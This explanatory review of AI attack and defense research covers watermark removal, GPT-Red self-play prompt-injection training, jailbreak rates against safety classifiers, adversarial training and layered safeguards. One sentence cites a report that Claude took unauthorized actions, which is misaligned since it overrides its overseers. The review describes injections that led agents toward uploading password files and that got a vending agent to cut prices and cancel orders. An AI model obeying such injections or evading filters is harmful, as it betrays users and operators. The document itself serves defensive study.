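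*Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) shows that adding a second watermark can erase the first or make it statistically insignificant. This attack requires only a program that embeds watermarks, so some attackers don't need a better generator.

Attribution can be harder to defeat when it doesn't rely on a hidden signal. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (2026) links a picture to its author by comparing it with what the author's generation settings produce. None of the regenerated pictures in the paper's test escaped attribution. The method helps artists claim their pictures, but someone spreading a fake has no reason to reveal the settings.

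### Can any watermark survive?

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) argue that an attacker with limited computing power can remove any watermark without significantly reducing the quality of the output. The attacker doesn't need to know how the watermark works or preserve the meaning of the original. If the task was to write an essay, the attacker only needs an unmarked essay that would earn the same grade.

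The attack makes many small random changes, such as replacing a few words, and keeps each one only if the quality hasn't fallen. Watermarked essays must be a small fraction of all good essays, or the detector would wrongly flag too many essays written by people. A long enough random walk among good essays should therefore end at an unmarked one.

The proof assumes that the attacker can judge quality accurately and that the small changes can carry the text far from its starting point in a reasonable number of steps. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve. A model that can write a good answer can probably also recognize one, and models that handle images and sound could extend the attack beyond text.

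They also offer a thought experiment about the watermarked model itself. Suppose a request has a million good answers, and the user adds an arbitrary mathematical condition that only about one of them meets. A model that can follow the instruction can no longer choose among the answers, and the watermark's signal depends on that choice. Models in 2023 couldn't do this reliably, but the example shows how better instruction-following could undermine a watermark.

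In experiments, the attack lowered the average watermark signal below the usual detection threshold for three text watermarking schemes. GPT-4 rated the quality of the original texts slightly higher than that of the attacked versions. This comparison included only texts on which the attack had succeeded, so it doesn't show how often an attack both removes the watermark and produces good text.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions more directly by attacking Llama 3.1 70B texts that carried one of three watermarks. The attacks made changes ranging from single words to whole documents. They removed the watermark 26% of the time on average, but only about 10% of the time if successes also had to pass a human check that the quality was intact. The best automated judge of text quality tested had an F1 score of 77% against human judgments, so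 an attacker relying on one would often accept damaged text or reject a good change.

They also gave language models an altered text and two possible originals. Even after as many as 1,000 changes, the models always identified the right one. This is good evidence that the altered text still depended on where the random walk started, whereas the second assumption requires that dependence to disappear. But a text can keep the argument of its original long after losing the watermark, so the 26% figure is a better measure of how well watermarks withstand removal in practice.

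Simple paraphrasing has worked better against some watermarks. Sadasivan and colleagues had a model reword watermarked passages repeatedly. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection fell from 99.8% to below 20% after five rounds, and people rated most of the rewordings highly. They attacked a green-list watermark, whereas two of the three watermarks that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested were designed to resist paraphrasing.

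The 2025 experiments suggest that the theorem's assumptions didn't hold for the models tested, but neither the theorem nor the experiments settle whether they will hold for better models. A direct test would run the same attack on the same watermark, using progressively stronger models to make and judge the changes. Attackers may not need this attack, though, because anyone with an unwatermarked open-weight model as good as the watermarked one can generate the essay or picture from scratch.

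## What defenders gain from the same models

Defenders can use generators too. For example, a deepfake detector became much better at catching clips from Veo and Grok after retraining on clips from one open generator. Developers also train language models to attack their own systems, add generated images to a classifier's training data, clean incoming pictures with diffusion models, and use language models to write training examples for safety filters. Few studies test whether a better generator would improve these defenses, which is a separate question from whether they work.

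### An attacker trained by self-play

Language models trained to resist known attacks often fail against new variants. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried to solve this problem with self-play. The company trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside a group of defending models, so that each side kept facing new behavior from the other. Most of the attacks were prompt injections.

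Each round starts with an ordinary task for a defender, such as finding a document or fixing some code. The training program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly interfere, such as one search result or the body of an email, and gives the attacker a goal, such as getting the defender to upload a password file. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on the defender, reads what the defender did and revises the draft. It then submits a final version, and the defender continues its task with that version in place. The attacker earns a reward if the attack works, unless it broke the rules, for instance by changing material that a real outsider couldn't reach. The defender earns its reward for both resisting the attack and finishing the task, because a defender rewarded only for resisting could do well by ignoring everything it read.

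When trained against only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow set of attacks, much as Microsoft's attackers had. Training against many defenders encouraged it to target each one's particular weaknesses. In a test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning that turns a recent GPT-5 model into a product, which makes it the largest published safety training run.

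Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people by recreating a 2025 prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a blog post about the same work, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-Red's training can't account for the whole gap, because unmodified GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the target.

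GPT-5.5 is the better comparison for judging the training, because GPT-Red began as the same model. GPT-Red used the testing tool more, but it also succeeded more often when both made the same number of test calls. On ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, the two did about equally well at first. GPT-5.5 then stalled on the harder tasks while GPT-Red kept succeeding. GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

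### GPT-5.6 after training on the attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections in training GPT-5.6. To test whether the model could also resist attacks it hadn't seen, Wallace and colleagues trained it on the half of the attacks that worked least often and tested it on the other half. They also held out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and every task involving agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted 89% of the attacks in the easiest held-out set but just over 50% in the hardest. Some scoring errors make 100% unreachable.

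In another held-out exercise, GPT-Red attacked a series of OpenAI models in the competition's scenarios. Its success rate fell with each successive model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. This figure is an average over attempts, so it isn't comparable with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios.

The exercise left out the safeguards around OpenAI's products, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often. But the attacker was GPT-Red, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. An adaptive evaluation would use an attacker that had learned to break GPT-5.6 in particular. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, apart from one scoring error, but people had written those attacks before the model existed.

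The protection may not extend far beyond prompt injection. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn conversations and images. Ma and colleagues' coding agents, for example, jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the same model, on every goal they tried.

OpenAI developed both the attacker and the target, ran the tests, and keeps GPT-Red internal, so outsiders can't repeat the tests. The results also don't isolate GPT-Red's contribution to GPT-5.6, which differs from its predecessors in many other ways. Several of those predecessors had also trained against earlier versions of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the blog post. OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce the model's ordinary abilities, but the post gives no figures. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved."

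### Whether a stronger attacker trains a stronger defender

In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained a small GPT-5-series model separately against three attackers: a fixed model that wrote attacks from instructions, a fixed model that could also test its drafts, and a model that learned by self-play. The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most resistant to direct prompt injections it hadn't seen.

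Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B, against attackers with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The table also includes AdvGame, an earlier method that trains an attacker and a defender together. The last column shows how often the defender answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Defender's training | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered |
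|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 85.9% | 99.2% |
| Against the 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 95.6% |
| Against the 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 88.8% |
| AdvGame, 7B attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 94.4% |

The larger attacker produced the more resistant defender, but that defender also refused 11% of the harmless requests instead of 4%, so some of its extra resistance may be general caution. The ten-point gap on WildJailbreak is only suggestive, because results had a standard deviation of about five points when Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated a similar training run. AdvGame did much better on WildJailbreak with the smaller attacker, although its defender refused more of the harmless requests in a second test. Training method seems to matter at least as much as the attacker's size.

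Together, the two experiments are fair evidence that a more effective attacker produces better training material. They are weaker evidence for OpenAI's larger hope, that each new model will make a stronger attacker and so help secure the next one, because GPT-Red had only one starting model and doubling the size of a small attacker is a modest test of general capability.

### Generated images for adversarial training

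For image classifiers, developers put the attack inside the training loop:

min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every i

The inner maximization is the usual pixel attack, which developers run on every training picture. Training then adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to lower the loss on the altered picture.

Researchers usually measure progress on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, with attacks that can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a classifier still labels correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for these defenses, includes for comparison an ordinary classifier that labels 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones.

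CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, which is too few for adversarial training to work well. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the robust accuracy of a classifier trained on these alone peaked at 54.4%, then fell to 45.3% as it overfitted. Adding a million pictures from a diffusion model raised robust accuracy to 63.4% and stopped the decline. The diffusion model had learned only from the same 50,000 pictures.

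The researchers then tested whether image quality mattered by varying the number of denoising steps in the same diffusion model and training a new classifier on a million images from each setting. In one version they specified the kind of object to generate, and in the other they let the model generate anything and labeled the images afterward.

| Denoising steps | FID, object specified | Robust accuracy | FID, object not specified | Robust accuracy |
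|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.8% | 37.78 | 57.2% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.8% | 2.64 | 61.9% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.4% | 1.96 | 62.5% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.0% | 2.01 | 62.2% |

This is better evidence of a generator's effect than most attack studies provide, because almost nothing else changed. Robust accuracy was highest where FID was lowest, but nearly all the gain came from replacing very bad pictures with good ones, and going from 10 steps to 20 added only about half a point. FID wasn't the only factor. The 10-step pictures with a specified object gave better results than the 20-step pictures without one, despite a worse FID, probably because their labels were more reliable.

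Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with a larger classifier and 50 million pictures. The previous record without outside photographs was 66.11%, set by a classifier trained on 100 million pictures from an older diffusion model. Better labels may explain part of that gain too.

### An estimated ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far this approach could go. They trained classifiers of eight sizes on generated pictures of seven qualities, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54, and fitted a formula to the results. One version can be written as

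L = A / N^α + B(1 + FID)^γ / D^β + E(1 + FID)^η

L is the loss on test pictures, which combines ordinary and attacked performance. N is the number of parameters in the classifier, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. The first term shrinks as the classifier grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third is a floor that only a better generator can lower. The floor is 0.56 at an FID of 1.76, and a perfect generator would lower it to 0.48, a reduction of about a seventh. Under another version of the formula, the reduction would be only about a twentieth.

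Bartoldson and colleagues used a formula to divide compute between model size and data. They trained a classifier with 300 million generated images, and it reached 73.71% robust accuracy. The classifier still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard in April 2026. A modified version had scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the modification reduced that to 73.10%.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited compute and perfect data. To see why, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best classifier. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label them, and 727 did not clearly show the original object. In some, the attack had changed the picture into a convincing image of something else, like the husky that turned into a wolf. If people could label all the remaining test pictures correctly,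 human accuracy under this attack would average 90.46%.

The two estimates agree closely, but neither is very secure. One is based on only three people, all from the research team. The other extrapolates a formula to human performance, which it predicts would take about 10^30 calculations, roughly a billion times as many as the best classifier needed. Some of the remaining errors come from how the benchmark defines an attack, and no generator can remove those.

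### Benefits beyond extra pictures

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, tested generated data on ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied, with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Four million generated pictures raised one classifier's robust accuracy from 49.4% to 54.3% and another's from 51.6% to 54.9%.

Huang and colleagues also used the diffusion model's internal activations. They trained the classifier to match its representation of an attacked picture to the diffusion model's representation of the original. This took the two ImageNet classifiers to 56.4% and 55.5%. The method adds no computation after training, because the finished classifier runs without the diffusion model.

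A control experiment replaced the diffusion model with a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy pictures instead of generating clean ones. On CIFAR-10, this gave 62.6% robust accuracy, compared with 64.1% with the diffusion model and 63.4% with neither. Learning to generate pictures therefore gave the network something useful that learning to classify noisy ones did not. Lei and colleagues had found nearly the opposite for attacks, where a classifier trained on noisy images could replace the diffusion model. Both results can hold because features that help an attack transfer to other models don't necessarily make a good training signal for a defender.

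Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason generated pictures help defenders. They note that generated pictures are easier to classify than real ones, and that classifiers trained on them concentrate the information they need in fewer dimensions, but they don't test whether this explains the benefit. The explanation is compatible with Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which quality mattered greatly up to a point and very little after that.

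Adversarial training makes classifiers less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, where every classifier had an ordinary counterpart with the same architecture, the adversarially trained ones were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on average. Generated data also reduces this loss of accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a million generated pictures raised accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from 84.6% to 91.1%.

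The training also protects mainly against small pixel changes, so it did little to stop Dai and colleagues' unrestricted diffusion attack.

### Diffusion models that clean the input

A defender can also clean each picture before classifying it, without changing the classifier. In diffusion purification, the defender adds enough random noise to mask an attacker's faint changes, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. Attackers use the same procedure to erase watermarks, and they too must add enough noise to mask the watermark without losing too much of the original picture.

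DiffPure (2022), the best-known version of this defense, reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It was hard to attack properly because a gradient-based attack has to trace each pixel's effect through dozens of denoising steps, which can take more memory than a computer has. The defense also adds different noise on each run, so a change that fools the system once may fail the next time.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, note that most earlier tests of these defenses relied on an attack that doesn't use the defense's gradients. Their evaluation method lowered DiffPure's score to 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) describes a stronger attack that recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, which saves enough memory to calculate the full gradient. The attack also averages over many random draws of the noise. It lowered DiffPure's robust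 accuracy to 45.83% on 512 test images.

The defense hadn't changed between these tests, so more than a third of its reported robustness was due to weak attacks. By then, adversarial training had passed 70% on the same collection. Huang and colleagues note that RobustBench excludes defenses that depend on randomness when they run, because adaptive attacks have broken so many of them.

Purification is also slow. Wang and colleagues estimate that purifying a picture takes tens of times as much computation as ordinary classification. A related method uses the diffusion model itself as the classifier. It adds noise to the picture, removes it once for each possible label, and picks the label that gives the closest match to the original. With ImageNet's 1,000 labels, this takes too much computation for most uses.

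These reevaluations changed the attack but kept the same defense, so none of them shows whether a better diffusion model would clean pictures more reliably. A better model could restore more detail after heavier noise, but attackers with a copy of it would also have a more accurate model of the defense.

### Denoising with a guarantee

Adding noise can provide a mathematical guarantee if the defender repeats the process and takes a vote. In this method, called randomized smoothing, the defender makes many copies of a picture, adds independent random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If that label wins with probability p, no attacker can change the result with a perturbation smaller than

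R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the average a point must be for a fraction p of a bell curve to lie below it. R limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ at 0.5, R is 0.64 if the label gets 90% of the votes and 1.16 if it gets 99%. The guarantee holds however good the attack is, because a small change to the picture shifts the noisy copies only slightly and so can't change many votes.

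Randomized smoothing guarantees a classifier's label by taking a vote over many noisy copies of a picture, but ordinary classifiers do badly on very noisy pictures, which weakens the guarantee. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2023), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. Their method guaranteed the correct label for 71% of ImageNet pictures against any change with an L2 norm of up to 0.5, 14 percentage points more than any earlier certified method and 30 more than an earlier method that also used a denoiser.

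The guarantee covers only very small changes. A total change of 0.5, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel color picture, shifts each color value by only about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Adversarial training on ImageNet usually allows four steps, about twelve times as much. The vote also takes many passes through both networks for each picture.

A better denoiser could help by restoring the object correctly in more of the copies, which raises p and therefore R in the formula. The 30-point gain fits this, but Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues also used a much stronger classifier than the earlier work did, so the diffusion model may not account for all of the gain. With too much noise, though, even a good denoiser would restore the wrong object, as in Schwethelm and colleagues' privacy tests.

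### Safety filters trained on written examples

Chatbot developers often put a separate classifier around the model to catch harmful requests and replies. Training the classifier takes many examples, including attacks that no one has tried yet, and a language model can write them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version. The developers write a list of rules, called a constitution, defining what is allowed. For chemistry, it might permit questions about household cleaning products and forbid instructions for making nerve gas. A language model then writes both permitted and forbidden requests and replies, and rewrites them in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. One classifier trained on these examples checks what the user sends. Another checks the chatbot's reply as it appears and can stop it partway through.

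The classifiers were designed to block universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on nearly any forbidden question. On a test set of jailbreaks written by a language model, they cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary requests refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the chatbot took 23.7% more computation.

People tested an early version for more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but it refused far too many harmless requests. The improved version did less well in a public challenge in February 2025, where four participants got through all eight levels within a week, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Participants could adapt to the filters' responses, whereas the attacks in the automated test were written in advance.

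*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a more efficient successor. A simple classifier screens every conversation by reading the chatbot's internal activations, and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier that reads the request and reply together. This takes about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything. In real use, the system refused 0.05% of requests. On a service with ten million daily requests, that rate would mean about 5,000 refusals a day, many of them probably mistaken.

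These results show that a language model can write useful training data for a filter, but not that a more capable model would produce a better filter, because the two systems differ in design as well as data. A fair test would have several language models each write the same number of examples from the same rules. It would then train filters of the same design, one on each set of examples, and test each filter against attackers who can adapt.

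Developers also use automated attackers to look for gaps in the whole system. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports more than 700,000 GPU hours of automated searching for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on one A100 data-center chip. This figure measures how hard OpenAI looked, and a different attacker could still find a jailbreak the search missed.

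## Does rising capability favor the attacker?

Attackers and defenders can both use better generators, so progress doesn't obviously help one side more than the other. Its net effect depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed relative to what a defender must spend to stop the attack. The argument that progress tips this balance toward attackers has five premises:

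1. Attackers obtain generators about as good as the defenders'.
2. Better generators make attacks succeed more often.
3. Defenses gain less from the same improvement.
4. Defenders commit first, and attackers adapt to what they find.
5. An attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to be reliable.

Even when generative models were poor, attackers moved after defenders and needed only one success. These advantages don't support the argument that rising capability favors attackers unless better models increase them.

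### Access to the strongest models

The best open-weight models, which an attacker can run in private with their refusals removed, are somewhat weaker than the best hosted ones. For each major open-weight release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available proprietary model reached the same score and the day the weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Amazon Ergo 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight leader in December 2026, was 64 days behind at release.

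Other measures give a longer lag. The research group Epoch AI reports that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public benchmarks may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

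The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Barry reached a similar figure for a newer model, GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities, and none of these comparisons reports how well the models write jailbreaks or imitate video.

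Laboratories also have models that they haven't released, which these figures leave out. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic give some models to selected partners first, and have slowed or paused other releases. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 was also good at this, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. (They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer.)

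Only some defenders get a head start. OpenAI could build GPT-Red from its best model and use it to attack its own systems, but a marketplace with an image filter or a hospital with a chatbot usually has no better access to models than an attacker does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects advanced AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also wants legislation to slow frontier development. If only the leading developers slowed down, open-weight models would catch up and the defenders' head start would shrink. Amodei calls for coordination with China as well, which could reduce that problem.

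Being a few months behind may not reduce an attacker's success much. Suppose the attacker's model scores 85% on an exam-style test and the target scores 88%. In Panfilov and colleagues' capability-gap formula, with the median slope, this gap would lower a 50% success rate to about 41%. The formula fits strong targets poorly, so the figure is a rough guide. Some attacks don't need a recent model. MarkNull, for example, removed watermarks with an image generator older than the ones that made the pictures.

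The first premise is therefore roughly true for most defenders after a delay of some months, but false for a developer that tests its systems with a stronger model than anyone outside can use.

### How much the generator contributes

The evidence that better generators strengthen attacks varies greatly by attack. For each attack, the table lists the comparison that comes closest to isolating the generator's effect.

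| Attack | Closest comparison | What else differed | Effect of a better generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing jailbreaks | 22 attacker models with the same methods, targets and tries | Size, age and training data | Success rose with exam scores |
| Breaking published image defenses | Two Claude models on the same 51 defenses | Size, age and training data | The newer model broke more than twice as many |
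| Fooling deepfake detectors | Seven video generators given the same descriptions | Compression | Higher-rated generators were somewhat harder to detect |
| Reconstructing faces from a classifier | Two GANs in the same attack | Tuning, and how easy each GAN is to search | Higher accuracy, but only as judged by another classifier |
| Making adversarial images that transfer | The same pixel attack with and without a diffusion model | Computing time | One to three percentage points |
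| Reconstructing data from embeddings | GAN attacks and diffusion attacks | Method and training | Unclear |
| Removing watermarks | Five attacks with the same generator | Method | Not tested |

The evidence that better generative models strengthen attacks is good for language models and agents, but much weaker for image generators. This may be because the two kinds of model play different roles in an attack. A language model that writes jailbreaks has to interpret a refusal, work out what caused it and choose another approach, so greater ability can help at every step. In an attack on a face classifier, the image generator mainly limits the search to realistic faces.

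For video, it is harder to tell whether rising capability favors the attacker. A deepfake depends almost entirely on the generator, but much of one detector's failure on new clips came from its old training data.

### Compute spent on attack and defense

To test whether defenses gain less than attacks, researchers would have to give attackers and defenders the same series of improving generators and compare the results. No one seems to have done this. The closest large experiment varied computing power rather than the generator.

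Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models from two language model families, ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models classified text, for example by deciding whether an email was spam. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the input, and the strongest was GCG, the gradient-guided search that Claudini's agents later improved on. An attack counted as a success only if the model had been right before the tokens were added.

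Among models without safety training, larger ones were not reliably harder to fool. When the task was classifying movie reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in the Pythia family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Using more compute for the attack raised its success rate smoothly against every model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which measures attacks by the compute they need, also finds that how much a larger model helps the defender depends on the attack.

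Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the new attacks to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. Five rounds cut GCG's success on several tasks from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance but used more total compute.

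To compare the two sides, the researchers worked out how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. This can be written approximately as

A = c × D^s

where A is the attacker's compute, D is the compute spent on adversarial training, and c and s are constants for a given model. If s were 1, doubling the defense would force the attacker to double as well. In the experiments, s was below 1 at every model size. With s at 0.5, for example, doubling the defense would raise the attacker's cost by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled would gain.

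This supports the premise, but Howe and colleagues also found that the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it. The defender would have to keep moving to larger models, because at any fixed size the attacker still gained when both sides doubled their compute.

The projection assumes that attack methods stay the same. Claudini's agents have since found better ways to search for these strings, which would let an attacker get the same result with less compute. Defenders can improve their methods too, and Howe and colleagues note that GCG is an inefficient way to generate attacks for training. They also did not test the filters and other safeguards that commercial developers add.

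A and D also measure compute used for different kinds of work. The defender trains the model once, while GCG in these experiments ran a separate search for every input. A spammer might use far less compute than the defender on one email but far more on ten million, unless the same string worked on many of them. The value of s describes how the compute requirements change, but it doesn't establish which side can meet them.

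The available evidence doesn't clearly show that generators themselves favor attackers. Adding diffusion-generated pictures to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by nine points in Wang and colleagues' experiment, while adding a diffusion model to a pixel attack gained at most three. The measures differ, so the comparison proves little, but it gives no reason to think defenders gain less. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' study, doubling the attacking model's size made it only slightly better at attacking after training, and also seemed to make it more useful for training a defender.

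### Longer reasoning as a defense

Reasoning models give defenders another way to benefit from compute, because the models can think longer before answering. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without adversarial training and without telling the models what kind of attack to expect. More reasoning made the models more resistant to a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attacks' success rate approached zero. In some important cases, however, extra reasoning didn't help reliably.

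Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, but only when the reasoning was hidden. When attackers could see the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely reason is that a longer chain of reasoning has more places where forbidden information can appear, even if the final answer is a refusal. Hiding the steps is only a partial solution, because attackers can sometimes extract them, and a model that uses tools while it reasons may be vulnerable in other ways.

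This defense offers little protection against an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight target, because they can read the model's reasoning. It suits hosted models better, though it makes developers pay for extra reasoning on harmless requests too, unless they can pick out the suspicious ones.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. It proposes that a model can apply its safety instructions to an attacked input only if the input's components resemble what the model saw in training. Adversarial training increases that resemblance. Consistent with this explanation, less robust models began to benefit from extra reasoning when the researchers made the attacks smaller. If the explanation is right, developers can't use reasoning as a substitute for adversarial training.

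### Who can still respond

Nasr and colleagues broke defenses that couldn't change during the test, but a real-world defender may be able to change its defenses in response, depending on what the attacker already has.

| What the attacker has | What the defender can still do |
|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Update it, add filters, limit queries, ban accounts or withdraw it |
| A copy of an open-weight model | Nothing to that copy |
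| A leaked embedding or gradient | Protect future data only |
| A fake video already posted | Retrain the detector and check the video again |

AISI points out that releasing a model's weights permanently gives up monitoring, account bans and the option of withdrawal.

With fake videos, the attacker has to move first, which reverses the usual order. The attacker can't change a file after releasing it, and a detector trained a month later can examine it. Later detection helps historians and courts, but it does little for investors who sold their shares within an hour of seeing a fabricated announcement.

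Limiting queries to a hosted model reduces what an attacker gains from repeated attempts. If each try has a 5% chance of success, cutting an attacker from 25 tries to three lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 72% to 14%. The limit has to apply to the person rather than the account, or the attacker can open more accounts. It is also less effective against attackers who develop their methods on other models and then need only a few queries, as with RedDarwin.

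Publishing a security fix can show attackers the weakness it repairs. Developers of the Firefox browser publish the code for a fix before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, which identified what each one repaired and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases. An attack that let a web page read any file on a visitor's computer cost about $1,000 in compute. A company that hosts its own AI model can avoid this delay between fix and update by switching every user to the new version at once, but a company that builds a product on someone else's open-weight model has to install each new version itself.

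Many organizations are slow to install updates. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who heads the AI company Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. His company used an open-weight model to help defend itself during a breach. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

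Agents let attackers adapt faster, but they also let developers find and fix weaknesses faster. Rising capability therefore probably increases the attacker's advantage from moving second mainly against defenders who can't change their systems or who take months to do so.

### One success against several layers

Even very capable models are less dependable than their usual scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

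No one was attacking the models in this test, but an attacker could search for the variants a model gets wrong and send only those. A safety filter with the same pattern of errors would therefore be much easier to beat than its average score implies. The test exaggerates how often the models fail at easy tasks, because the researchers started only from questions that at least one of their trial models had gotten wrong.

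Kelly and colleagues' results also suggest that reliability improves with capability. The five best models scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on the stricter measure, while the lowest score in a comparison of 12 models was 18.6%. Progress was less even for images. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

A defender can also use several imperfect safeguards together. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how much this helps. If an attempt gets past each of n layers with probability p, and the layers fail independently, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets past them all is

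L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

This is the formula for repeated attempts, with p^n as the chance that each one succeeds. Suppose every layer misses 10% of attacks. Three layers let through one attempt in a thousand, so an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With six layers, the chance falls to 0.1%. Each extra layer means the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which is why Lohn concludes that a few more defenses can offset an enormous increase in the number of attacks.

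But real layers often share weaknesses. If a chatbot and both of its filters come from the same base model, one unusual phrasing might fool all three. If one attempt in a thousand exploits such a weakness, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has at least a 63% chance of success, no matter how many layers with the same weakness the defender adds.

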